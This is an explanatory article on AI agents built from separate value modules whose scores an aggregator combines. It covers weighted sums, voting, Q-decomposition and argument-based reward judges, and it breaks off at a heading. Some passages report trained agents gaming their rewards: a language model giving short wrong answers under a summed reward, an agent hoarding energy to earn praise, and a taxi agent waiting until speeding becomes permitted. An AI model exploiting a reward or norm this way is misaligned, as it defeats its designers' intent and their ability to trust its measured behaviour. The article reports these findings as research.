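# Decision systems built from separate value modules

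## Modules, aggregators and a worked example

A value-module system is an artificial agent with several *modules*, which each judge the available actions by one value or goal, such as health, autonomy or honesty, and an *aggregator*, which combines their judgements into a single decision. Engineers have built such systems in reinforcement learning, in robotics and, more recently, from language models. Philosophers study the same structure in work on moral uncertainty, where the modules are ethical theories and the problem is how to act when one is unsure which theory is right. Depending on the field, a module may also be called a subagent, an advisor, a delegate or a judge.

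An agent has to choose one action even when its modules disagree. Suppose a care robot looks after a patient who refuses a prescribed medicine. The robot can tell the family (T), try again to persuade the patient (P), or respect the refusal and stay silent (R). Three modules each score these options from 0 to 10, with higher scores for options that are better by that module's value. Each module also has a *credence*, the weight or degree of belief that the designer assigns to its value, and the credences sum to one.

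| Module | Credence | T: tell the family | P: persuade again | R: respect and stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.35 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0.45 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Honesty | 0.20 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but machine ethicists have studied similar cases for years. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated one called the Medication Dilemma. An elderly resident snoozes a reminder once, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine is still untouched. It can report the incident to an off-site care worker, log it and reset the timer, or remind the resident again. Their software computes a wellbeing score and an autonomy score for each option. Reporting lowers the autonomy score as much as disobeying the resident would, whereas logging gets a positive autonomy score, on the assumption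 that the resident meant to skip the dose. A robot that keeps reminding the resident ends up with the same outcome as one that only logs the missed dose, even though another reminder looks like a compromise.

### Why a committee of values is not an ensemble

Ensemble methods are a standard way to pool judgements in machine learning. They train several models on the same task and combine their answers. Rokach (2009), in *Ensemble-based classifiers*, traces the reasoning to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. Three jurors who are each right 60% of the time give a majority that is right 64.8% of the time. Rokach's other example is Francis Galton's visit to a livestock fair, where hundreds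 of people guessed the weight of an ox. Nobody guessed the true weight of 1,198 pounds, but the average guess was 1,197.

Averaging worked at the fair because all the guesses were about one ox and their errors cancelled. The scores in the table above don't estimate a single quantity. Health gives T a 10 and Autonomy gives it a 0, and both scores may be correct, since telling the family can be very good for the patient's health and very bad for the patient's control over their own life. Their average, 5, is not a better estimate of either effect.

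A method built for ensembles can therefore do damage when the modules stand for different values. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) presents a way to merge the moral scores of several language models into a consensus by estimating how reliable each model is. This is reasonable if all the models are meant to measure the same thing. In the care robot, Health and Honesty both rank R last while Autonomy ranks it first, so the method would probably rate Autonomy as unreliable, and the robot would lose the only module that represents the patient's wishes.

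The boundary between the two kinds of system is not perfectly sharp. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes its framework as a generalisation of ensemble learning. The framework covers both specialised advisors with separate goals and earlier systems in which five different learning algorithms each tackled the whole task.

### From Pandemonium to the Society of Mind

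The idea of a machine made of competing parts goes back at least to *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959), which proposed a pattern recogniser made of many parallel processes. As Sinauer's *Sensation & Perception, 4e* retells it, "feature demons" respond to parts of an image, such as a stroke or an angle. Above them are "cognitive demons", one per letter, which shout when they hear from the feature demons for their letter, and shout louder the more certain they are. A "decision demon" at the top hears only this shouting and has no access to the image or the feature demons. The volume works as a score, and the decision demon is an aggregator that picks the highest one.

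Selfridge gave two reasons for the design. Parallel processing is often the easier and more natural way to handle data, and it is "easier to modify an assembly of quasi-independent modules" than a machine whose parts all interact at once. The demons of Pandemonium do not represent different values, however. The decision demon's task is to identify the letter on the page, which has a correct answer.

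Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) introduced conflict between goals. Minsky began developing its theory of human thinking with Seymour Papert at MIT in the early 1970s. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) connects the theory to a robot the two had built to copy children's block structures, from which they learned that no single method was adequate even for stacking blocks. Minsky called the simple components of a mind agents, and groups of them agencies. In the book's section *Conflict*, a child at play has one agent, Builder, that makes towers and another, Wrecker, that knocks them down. The two conflict when Wrecker is ready to smash a tower that Builder would make taller.

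Minsky proposed that a lasting conflict between the two moves upward, rather than being settled by weighing one against the other. It weakens Play-with-Blocks, the agent in charge of both, against rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, Play itself loses control to Eat or Sleep. Minsky calls this the principle of non-compromise, a term Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces from the book. In *Papert's Principle*, Minsky (1988) applies it to a child judging which of two quantities is more. An administrator that goes by appearance answers "more" if the thing looks taller and "less" if it looks thinner. If it looks both taller and thinner, the administrator gives no answer, and the question passes to other agencies.

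This would be an odd arrangement for a care robot, because if Health and Autonomy stayed deadlocked, the robot would turn to some other task. Singh notes that although the book is popular, few people have tried to implement much of its theory.

### Where in the process the values meet

Designers of working systems must choose where to combine the modules' values. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, observe that an agent has only one body, so it must resolve conflicts somewhere between noticing what the environment offers and acting on it. Designers use four such points, and the earlier they combine the values, the less of the original disagreement between modules survives.

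In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a *reward*, a number it receives after it acts. It learns a *policy*, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. A designer can combine values in the reward by adding the rewards for health, autonomy and honesty into one number before training starts. The finished agent then contains no modules. Developers of language models often work this way. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, whose training combined automatic checks of correctness, a learned reward model and a length-based reward with an explicit weight. It also notes the standing difficulty of keeping any one component from dominating.

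Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that adding rewards together can teach a model to give short, wrong answers. They trained language models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. One problem asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, a small model reasoned to the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens (word fragments). After training on the sum of the two rewards, it replied "1" in eight tokens. Brevity is much easier to achieve than correctness, and a plain sum counts a point for either equally. A larger model solved 22% of problems within four attempts under the summed reward, compared with 58% when brevity earned credit only if the answer was also right.

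**In the action scores.** Here the modules survive training. Each one learns *Q-values*: the Q-value of an action is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking that action in a given situation, usually with later rewards counting for less. The modules share one set of actions, but each has its own reward and sometimes its own partial view of the situation. In the simplest version that Laroche and colleagues analyse, the aggregator adds the modules' Q-values and takes the action with the highest total:

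$$Q_{\Sigma}(x,a) = \sum_j w_j\, Q_j(x_j,a)$$

where *x* is the situation, *x<sub>j</sub>* the part of it that module *j* takes in, *a* an action and *w<sub>j</sub>* the module's weight. The scores in the care robot's table can be read in this way, with Health's 10 for T standing for the health benefit to expect from telling the family. Dulberg and colleagues used the same rule for a simulated creature with four bodily needs and one learner for each need.

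A variant for language models treats every possible next token as an action. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave one network a separate output layer for each objective, such as helpfulness or honesty. Each layer scores all the candidate tokens, and the system adds the weighted scores as it writes. A user can change the weights without retraining, which is impossible once a designer has merged the rewards.

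A module may recommend only its top-ranked action, or it may output a list of acceptable actions. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes an architecture in which a moral module determines which types of action are permissible and a separate decision-making module chooses among them. With either output, the aggregator does not need to compare numbers from different sources, but it also has no information about how strongly a module ranks one option above another.

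Modules that are language models can exchange reasons in ordinary prose. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) describes groups of three language-model agents that discuss a moral dilemma over several rounds and then record private reflections. The conversation is the aggregator, and as the title indicates, it can move the group's judgement away from what its members would have concluded alone.

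### The same opinions, three decisions

How much an aggregator can do with a module's output depends on what the numbers mean. In the usual formal account, which Szabo and Modgil (2026) set out in *Accounting for Context*, an ethical theory is a function *t* that assigns a real number *t(a)* to each action *a*, and *b* ranks at least as high as *a* whenever *t(a)* ≤ *t(b)*. Credences are positive weights that sum to one. Szabo and Modgil mostly read these weights as the shares of a population that endorse each theory, though the weights can also express one person's confidence in each theory.

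A ranking carries less information than a set of scores. Health's ranking is T, then P, then R. Its scores of 10, 6 and 0 also show that moving from R to P gains more health (6 points) than moving from P to T (4 points), provided that equal differences in score represent equal differences in health. Knowing whether one point of Health is worth as much as one point of Autonomy requires a *common scale*, a unit in which scores from different modules can be compared. Two modules can each have meaningful intervals but different units, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do.

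The care robot's decision depends on how its designer handles this. The credence-weighted sum for P is 0.35 × 6 + 0.45 × 5 + 0.20 × 8 = 5.95. The table below compares this rule with a vote in which each module's full credence goes to its highest-scoring option, and with the same sum after Health's scores are multiplied by ten.

| Rule | T | P | R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence-weighted sum | 4.7 | 5.95 | 4.7 | P |
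| Credence-weighted first-choice vote | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | R |
| Sum, with Health's scores × 10 | 36.2 | 24.85 | 4.7 | T |

Persuasion wins the sum because every module gives it at least a tolerable score. It comes last in the vote, where only first choices count and only Honesty ranks it first. In the bottom row, every module's preferences are the same, but Health scores the options on a scale of 0 to 100. This multiplies Health's scores by ten, though a smaller factor can also change the decision. The sum picks T when the factor is above roughly 1.9 and R when it is below roughly 0.4, so the choice of Health's unit is enough to produce any of the three decisions. (Adding a constant to all of Health's scores would change nothing, because every option would gain the same amount.) This defect is called *scale sensitivity*, and it is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises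 developers to normalise each reward before they weight it.

### Two conditions on a good aggregator

Theorists also judge aggregators by general conditions. The *Pareto condition* requires that if every module ranks A above B, the aggregator does not choose B. This rules out none of the care robot's three options, because each comes first in some module's ranking. It would rule out a fourth option, lecturing the patient sternly, with scores of 5 from Health, 4 from Autonomy and 7 from Honesty, because all three modules rank P higher.

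Szabo and Modgil found that a broad class of aggregators, including the weighted sum, violates this seemingly obvious principle once credences depend on the circumstances. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. It has no time to work out the long-run effects of saving the insulin, so it should place less credence than usual in a utilitarian verdict on that option. Suppose a utilitarian theory scores two options 10 and 9, a rule-based theory scores them 2 and 1, and both theories have a credence of 0.5. The first option wins by 6 to 5. If the utilitarian credence is cut to a tenth of its value for the first option alone, and the credences are rescaled to sum to one, that option's total drops to about 2.7 and it loses, although both theories still prefer it. Szabo and Modgil see this as a form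 of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they do not think it necessarily counts against adjusting the credences.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that adding a losing option does not change which option wins. First-choice voting fails this requirement in the care robot example. If the patient has no family, the only options are P and R. Health and Honesty both vote for P, which wins by 0.55 to 0.45. If the patient has a family, Health votes for T instead. T loses, but R now beats P, so the robot no longer tries to persuade the patient.

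### The rival views

The simplest proposal is to add up the modules' scores, weighted by credence. This requires a common scale for the scores, which the proposal must defend. A second proposal gives each value equal voting power before applying the credences, so that a module gains no influence by scoring in larger numbers. In a moral parliament, delegates for each value bargain with one another, giving way on some matters in return for support on others. Some designers let certain values forbid actions outright, however well those actions score on other values. Others use an *arbiter*, an aggregator that decides case by case which module or modules to follow. In the newest systems, language-model agents discuss the case until they agree.

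These camps also disagree about whether any rule can combine conflicting judgements consistently. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem casts doubt on this for rules that use only rankings. The camps are also divided over whether separate modules do better than a single agent that weighs everything itself.

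## Adding up the modules' scores

The simplest aggregator is the weighted sum. With the credences as weights, the care robot's highest-scoring option is to try persuasion again (P), with a total of 5.95. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that any aggregator that meets three fairly mild conditions must rank options as a weighted sum would, even if its procedure looks different.

### Harsanyi's theorem

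Harsanyi was writing about a society and its members, but the proof works equally well for an aggregator and its modules. It concerns preferences over gambles, such as a coin toss that leads to T on heads and to R on tails. The premises are:

1. Each module's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The preferences must cover every pair of gambles and contain no cycles. No outcome may be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). If A is better than B, then a gamble on A must also be better than the same gamble with B in its place (independence). A module that satisfies these axioms ranks gambles by their expected score.
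2. The aggregator's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every module is indifferent between two gambles, so is the aggregator.

It follows that the aggregator ranks options by a total of the form

$$U(a) = c + \sum_j w_j\,u_j(a)$$

where *u<sub>j</sub>(a)* is module *j*'s score for option *a*, *w<sub>j</sub>* is a fixed weight and *c* is a constant that makes no difference to the decision. Suppose the aggregator also prefers A to B whenever at least one module does and no module prefers B. Then the weights can all be positive.

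The coin toss shows why the total has to be a sum. By premise 3, two gambles with the same scores from every module must get the same total, so the aggregator's total can depend only on those scores. Each module's score for the toss is halfway between its scores for T and R. The aggregator obeys the same axioms, so its total for the toss must also be halfway between its totals for T and R. The same reasoning applies to any odds and any pair of options, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) meets this requirement in every case.

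A rule that rates each option by its lowest score, for instance, fails the test. It gives T and R a total of 0 each, because Autonomy gives T a 0 and Health gives R a 0. But the expected scores for the coin toss are 5 from Health, 5 from Autonomy and 3.5 from Honesty, so the rule gives the toss 3.5. It therefore ranks the toss above both of its possible outcomes.

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that this can be reasonable. If two people need something that only one of them can have, a coin toss gives each a fair chance, and a decent society might prefer that to picking one of them. The objection is strong when the modules stand for different people, but weaker when they stand for values, because a value such as autonomy can't be treated unfairly. A designer can also reject continuity, and has to if they think some values should never give way to others.

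The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't supply them. The axioms fix each module's scores only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, so a designer can multiply Health's scores by ten, divide its weight by ten and get the same decisions.

### Credences as weights

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty fill the gap with credences. Their rule is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, where an action's choiceworthiness is the strength of the case for it according to one ethical theory. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turn the rule into a reward for a learning agent:

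$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(s,a,s')$$

Here *C<sub>i</sub>* is the credence in theory *i*, and *W<sub>i</sub>* is that theory's score for taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s′*.

The main argument for the rule is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. A doctor who is unsure whether a drug is safe considers both how likely a bad reaction is and how bad it would be, so a small chance of death can rule the drug out. Expected choiceworthiness treats moral uncertainty the same way, so a theory with a modest credence can settle a decision when the stakes are high according to that theory. Suppose the care robot's patient is refusing a vital heart drug, and Health therefore scores T at 30 instead of 10. The total for T rises to 11.7 and the robot tells the family, although the credence in Health is still only 0.35.

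Adding the scores also allows compromises. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, one theory scores three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them at 100, 99 and 0. The middle action has the highest weighted sum unless one of the theories has a credence above 0.99. A rule that follows only one theory never picks it. With fixed weights, the sum also satisfies the Pareto condition and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because each option's total depends only on its own scores.

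### Voting on the steering wheel

Roboticists were using weighted sums well before machine ethicists were. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, in which modules vote on how a mobile robot should move. The system drove the Navlab vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, among others.

Each steering module in DAMN gives every possible steering command a vote between −1 and +1. The obstacle module votes for turns that are clear of obstacles, mildly against near misses, and against turns that would hit an obstacle, more strongly the nearer it is. Other modules vote for commands that follow the road or lead to a destination. The aggregator multiplies the votes by the modules' weights, adds them up, smooths the result and chooses the steering command at the peak. In one illustration, one module's votes peaked at a curvature of 0.040 and another's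 at zero, which is straight ahead, and the resulting command was 0.033.

Rosenblatt stresses that the system combines votes rather than averaging commands. If a tree stands in the road and one module commands a left turn while another commands a right turn, averaging the commands would send the robot straight into the tree. Adding votes avoids this, because the obstacle module can vote against going straight. Many earlier robots gave control to the module with the highest priority, which also avoids the tree but discards the output of all the other modules.

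The exact weights mattered less than one might expect. The vehicle reached its goals without hitting anything when obstacle avoidance was weighted at 0.75 and goal seeking at 0.25, and again at 0.9 and 0.1. But unlike in a system that combines moral values, DAMN's modules all voted on the same scale, and its engineers could watch the vehicle to see whether the balance was right. DAMN also chose the vehicle's speed without adding up votes. Each module gave the highest speed that met its own constraint, and the aggregator took the lowest of these, so the other modules could not override the limit that kept the vehicle from tipping over.

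### Q-decomposition

In most of DAMN's modules, the votes came from rules or planning algorithms that engineers had written. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the modules learn their scores from experience. One step of their method runs as follows:

1. Each module sends the aggregator its Q-value for every available action.
2. The aggregator adds the Q-values and takes the action with the highest sum.
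3. The situation changes, and each module receives its own reward.
4. Each module adjusts its Q-value for the action just taken, moving it towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the new situation.

Russell and Zimdars argue that this works better than having modules only recommend actions. In the care robot, recommendations alone would not show that P is tolerable to all three modules. Nathan Sprague and Dana Ballard published an equivalent method in the same year under the name greatest-mass Sarsa, where "greatest mass" means the largest summed Q-value.

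The difficult part is the last step, because each module needs an estimate of what the new situation is worth, and that depends on what the agent will do there. The two standard learning rules handle this differently. In *Sarsa*, the module moves its Q-value towards

$$r_j + \gamma\,Q_j(x', a')$$

where *r<sub>j</sub>* is the module's reward, *x′* is the new situation, *a′* is the action that the agent actually takes next and *γ* is the discount factor, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. In *Q-learning*, the module uses its own best next action instead:

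$$r_j + \gamma\,\max_{a'} Q_j(x', a')$$

Q-learning values each action as if the agent will take its own best action at the next step. This is reasonable for an agent that works alone, but in a committee the aggregator chooses the action, not the module. Ecoffet and Lehman call this mistake an "illusion of control". Russell and Zimdars found that the committee reaches the best overall policy if every module uses Sarsa, and behaves worse if each module uses Q-learning.

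Suppose the care robot is considering an action that would lead to the dispute over the medicine. Under Q-learning, Health's score assumes the robot will then choose T (10 points), Autonomy's assumes R (10 points) and Honesty's assumes P (8 points). The weighted sum of these scores is 9.6, but the robot can take only one action, and the best is worth 5.95, so the sum is 3.65 too high. The robot would therefore enter the dispute even if it could avoid it by asking the doctor for a different medicine, which has a total of 8.

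Sarsa avoids this because all the modules use the same next action. Adding up their weighted targets gives

$$\sum_j w_j\left[r_j + \gamma\,Q_j(x',a')\right] = r + \gamma\,Q_{\Sigma}(x',a')$$

where *r* is the weighted sum of the rewards. The right-hand side is the target of a single Sarsa learner trained on the summed reward. So a committee that learns in this way makes no worse decisions than one agent that weighs everything itself, but it makes no better ones either. Any advantage has to come from elsewhere, for example from modules that can ignore most of the situation and therefore learn faster.

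However, Laroche and colleagues point out that a module with only partial information can't accurately learn the value of the agent's actual behaviour, because that behaviour depends on information the module lacks. For instance, Health may have no information about the patient's earlier instructions, so it can't predict when Autonomy will determine the decision. The modules' learning is therefore no longer guaranteed to settle down.

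### The sum of maxima

Many designers nonetheless used Q-learning inside the modules, and Laroche and colleagues worked out what goes wrong. If each module uses its own best next action, the aggregator's estimate of the next situation is a sum of maxima. The correct value is the maximum of a sum, and the first can never be smaller than the second:

$$\sum_j w_j \max_{a'} Q_j(x'_j, a') \;\geq\; \max_{a'} \sum_j w_j\, Q_j(x'_j, a')$$

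The left side uses a separate action for each module, while the right side uses one action for all of them. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best for every module, so the agent overrates exactly the situations where its modules disagree about the best action.

In the worst case, the agent stops acting. Suppose two modules each have one goal worth 1 point, the discount factor is 0.9, and reaching either goal ends the task. If the agent goes for the first goal, it scores 1 from the first module and 0 from the second. If it waits, it scores 0.9 from each module, because each module's score assumes that the agent will reach that module's goal at the next step. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 and acting scores 1, so the agent waits. The scores are the same at every step, so it waits forever. Waiting is actually worth at most 0.9, since the agent can reach only one of the goals.

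The agent stalls if *γ*(*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>) is greater than both *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, where *γ* is the discount factor and *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the values of the two goals. With two equal goals, any discount factor above 0.5 is enough. With ten, by the same arithmetic, anything above 0.1 is enough. Laroche and colleagues compare the result to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. The donkey faces a tie, which a coin toss would break, but a tie-breaking rule wouldn't help the agent because waiting scores strictly higher than either goal.

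Laroche and colleagues call such a situation an *attractor*. An agent caught in one may stand still or wander among similar situations without ever finishing anything. Attractors can also occur in tasks that continue after the agent reaches a goal. In another example, an agent stands against a wall with three fruits nearby, and a step towards any one of them is a step away from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step towards a fruit scores 2.36 and bumping into the wall scores 2.43, so the agent bumps into the wall indefinitely.

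There are two ways to be sure of avoiding this. One is to use modules for which no action is ever worse than losing a turn, as in some scheduling problems, where work on one job doesn't undo progress on another. The other is to keep the discount factor low. If the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative, a factor of at most 1/(*n* − 1) is safe, where *n* is the number of available actions. With four directions of movement, that means a factor of one third or less, so the agent gives very little weight to distant rewards.

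### Egocentric, agnostic and empathic planning

Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions that a module can make about the agent's next action. An *egocentric* module assumes that the agent will take the action the module itself scores highest, as in Q-learning. An *agnostic* module assumes that all actions are equally likely. An *empathic* module assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest weighted sum, which is the one the aggregator will choose. This resembles Sarsa, except that Sarsa also learns from the random actions the agent tries during training.

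Applied to the care robot, the three assumptions put different values on arriving at the dispute over the medicine:

| Planning method | Assumed next action | Value of arriving at the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Each module's own favourite | 9.60 |
| Agnostic | T, P or R with equal probability | 5.12 |
| Empathic | P, the aggregator's choice | 5.95 |

Agnostic planning produces no attractors, because an average of sums equals a sum of averages, but it makes the agent too cautious. An agent whose planning assumes random future moves will not cross a bridge, since a few random steps could take it over the edge. Empathic planning gives the correct value, and it leads to the best overall policy if every module has access to the whole situation. With partial views, the modules have to estimate the aggregator's choice, and the best policy is no longer guaranteed.

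The team tested all three in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through an 11 × 11 maze with 75 possible places for fruit, each with a one-half chance of holding one. Eating a fruit adds 1 point, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts subtracts 10. The game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps. The game has about 10<sup>28</sup> possible situations, far too many to list in a table, so the team gave each fruit location its own module, which receives only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there.

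As the theory predicts, the egocentric agent with a discount factor of 0.9 went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghosts perfectly but collected little fruit. With a factor of 0.4, the egocentric agent was close to optimal. Since 0.4 is slightly above the guaranteed limit of one third, the guarantee is evidently stricter than this game requires. The agnostic agent, at 0.9, was poor at collecting fruit near ghosts and rarely cleared the maze. The empathic agent, also at 0.9, came close to optimal after only ten rounds of training, though it took about 20 more turns to finish a game than the egocentric agent at 0.4.

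Lowering the discount factor looked like the better fix for this game, but less so once the researchers added random noise to the rewards. A fruit five steps away is worth 0.59 points at a factor of 0.9 but only about 0.01 at 0.4, which even slight noise can obscure. The empathic agent outperformed the egocentric one even when the empathic agent's noise had 100 times the variance.

Egocentric scores are at least easy to learn. In a separate test on a 5 × 5 grid, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on only 1,000 example situations. The networks learned the egocentric scores most easily, and even more easily when they had a separate output for each fruit. However, an agent that knew the egocentric scores perfectly would collect fruit much less efficiently than one that knew the correct values perfectly.

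### What became of the method

Pac-Boy is a small game, and the learning algorithms of 2003 and 2017 are now mostly of historical interest. Later researchers kept the idea of separate, summable Q-values but often used it to make a single agent's choices easier to understand. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues built it into actor-critic methods, a broad class of modern algorithms in which one network acts and another evaluates. They wanted to help designers find out why training had failed, and they included a measure of how much each part of the reward influences the agent.

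Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used the separate values to explain individual choices. They look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages of the chosen action. In the care robot, P gains 2.25 weighted points over T on Autonomy and 0.4 on Honesty, and loses 1.4 on Health. Autonomy alone outweighs the loss, so "telling the family would override the patient's wishes" is a sufficient explanation. For P over R, the explanation has to mention both Health (2.1) and Honesty (1.4), because neither alone outweighs the loss of 2.25 on Autonomy. A strength of the weighted sum is that each module's contribution to the decision is a number, and these numbers add up exactly to the difference between the options' scores.

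### Judges that turn arguments into rewards

Some machine ethicists add up the values one stage earlier, in the reward. *AJAR* (2023) presents a framework in which a set of judges supervises learning agents that share out energy on a smart grid. Rémy Chaput's thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* describes one judge for each of four values: affordability, security of supply, environmental sustainability and inclusiveness, which here means equal comfort for all users.

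Each judge has a graph of arguments for and against the claim that an action respected its value, and some of the arguments attack others. After an agent acts, the judge discards the arguments that aren't true of the situation. It then keeps each remaining argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers are defeated by other surviving arguments. In the simplest version, the judge's reward is the number of surviving arguments for the claim divided by the number for or against it, or 0.5 if there are none of either kind. An aggregator then combines the four judges' rewards into one.

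Chaput uses arguments because people can read and repair them. Suppose an agent learns to hoard energy in one hour to earn praise for giving it away in the next. A designer can add the argument "the agent hoarded energy in the previous step" and let it attack "the agent gave energy away". The agent then earns no praise for giving energy away right after hoarding it.

Chaput tried several ways of combining the rewards. Averaging them lets an agent neglect one value if it does well on the others. Taking the lowest of the four rewards forces the agent to work on its weakest value, but if a badly designed graph never awards more than 0.2, the agent receives 0.2 whatever it does and learns nothing about the other values. To avoid this, Chaput picked one judge's reward at random, with lower rewards more likely to be picked. For example, rewards of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 have probabilities of 75%, 17%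 and 8%.

In simulated grids of 26 and 101 buildings, the agents scored above 0.9 out of 1 with every method. The score is the average reward from the judges, so it measures how well the agents learned to satisfy the judges, not whether the judges' arguments were good. Chaput also concedes that a single combined reward keeps the agent from detecting moral dilemmas. Two judges that award 1 and 0 produce the same average as two that both award 0.5, so an agent that receives only the average can't learn to treat the first case as a conflict.

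*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on AJAR but does not add everything together. Its pipeline deals with norms, such as traffic rules, instead of moral values, and uses arguments from models of several stakeholders to determine whether a norm applies at a given moment. In the main example, a norm forbids an autonomous taxi to stop on the road. The taxi company's model includes the argument that taxis are exempt. The law enforcement model includes the counterargument that the exemption lapses if there is a parking space nearby.

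The pipeline counts −1 for each applicable norm that the taxi breaks and adds these up, but keeps the total separate from the reward for carrying passengers. The agent learns one set of Q-values for violations and another for the task. It first narrows the options to those with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest task reward. If stopping on the road for a customer is worth 100 points with one violation, and driving to the parking space at 50 km/h is worth 60 points with none, the taxi drives to the parking space. A weighted sum would make the same choice only if it deducted more than 40 points for a violation, and Alcaraz objects that no fixed penalty is large enough if the reward an agent might gain by breaking a norm is unlimited.

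In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, the taxi agent earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a norm. In a variant that removed the penalty for waiting for a passenger, speeding was allowed if the passenger was late, and passengers counted as late only in the evening, so the agent waited until evening and then drove fast. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, which can't be detected by counting violations because the agent commits none.

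*Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) outlines a project for 2026 and 2027 that continues work on these judges, using argumentation both to build and to explain the rewards that teach agents to follow moral values. Human designers, who need not be AI experts, define those values.

### The choice of unit

The main objection to the weighted sum is that it is sensitive to scale, so it cannot distinguish high stakes from small units. When Health scored T at 30 because the patient needed a heart drug, it was right for the sum to change. But the sum would have changed in the same way if Health's designer had chosen a unit one third the size.

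Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate the problem with the trolley dilemma. A runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. A utilitarian theory scores each choice at minus the number of people hit. A rule-based theory gives −1 for diverting the trolley, because the agent would then be causing the harm, and 0 for doing nothing. If the agent gives the two theories equal credence and adds their weighted scores, it diverts the trolley when more than two people are on the main track. But −1 is arbitrary, and −10 would express the same preferences. With −10, the agent diverts the trolley only when more than eleven people are on the main track. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that no fact determines which figure is correct.

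Using credences as weights assumes that the modules' scores are already on a common scale. If a change of unit multiplies Health's scores by ten, that is no reason to cut the credence in Health to a tenth. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply a common scale, because its weights can be adjusted to offset any change of unit.

Forcing all scores into the same range, as AJAR's simplest judges do with rewards between 0 and 1, doesn't make them comparable. Suppose the available actions score between 0 and 1 for affordability but only between 0.4 and 0.6 for sustainability. Affordability can then change the average of the two scores five times as much as sustainability can, perhaps only because of how someone drew the graphs used to assign the scores.

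A designer who knows which trade-offs are acceptable can set the weights without a natural unit, by deciding how large a gain in health would justify a given loss of autonomy. DAMN's users set their weights more or less this way. But these weights reflect the designer's own view of the trade-off, not a degree of belief in each theory, and someone torn between a utilitarian and a rule-based theory has no settled view of the trade-off.

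Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the sum should have a more limited role. They would use it to merge theories that share a unit, then let the merged theory and the remaining ones vote. One version divides each theory's scores by their typical spread before the vote.

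## Giving each value the same voting power

For modules with no common scale, Ecoffet and Lehman start from *proportional say*, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on the credence in it and not on the scale of its scores. Philosophers had proposed similar principles for people unsure which ethical theory is right, but Ecoffet and Lehman were the first to build learning agents based on one.

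More than one rule fits the principle. An agent could pick a module at random, with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and do whatever that module ranks first. Ecoffet and Lehman reject this rule because it never picks a compromise and eventually acts on every theory. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours permanently shutting down the internet, an agent that picks at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of doing it.

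They turn to voting instead. Every theory gets the same budget and pays the same price for votes, and the aggregator multiplies its votes by its credence. Giving bigger budgets to theories with higher credence is not equivalent, because the result can then depend on how the theories are divided. Suppose that casting *v* votes costs *v*², and that utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology, the rule-based theory, has 0.4. Budgets of 0.6 and 0.4 buy 0.77 and 0.63 votes, so utilitarianism wins. If a philosopher then distinguishes two versions of deontology that agree about the case at hand, each with a credence of 0.2, their budgets together buy 0.89 votes, and deontology wins. With equal budgets and credence-weighted votes, the split does not change the result.

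### Nash voting

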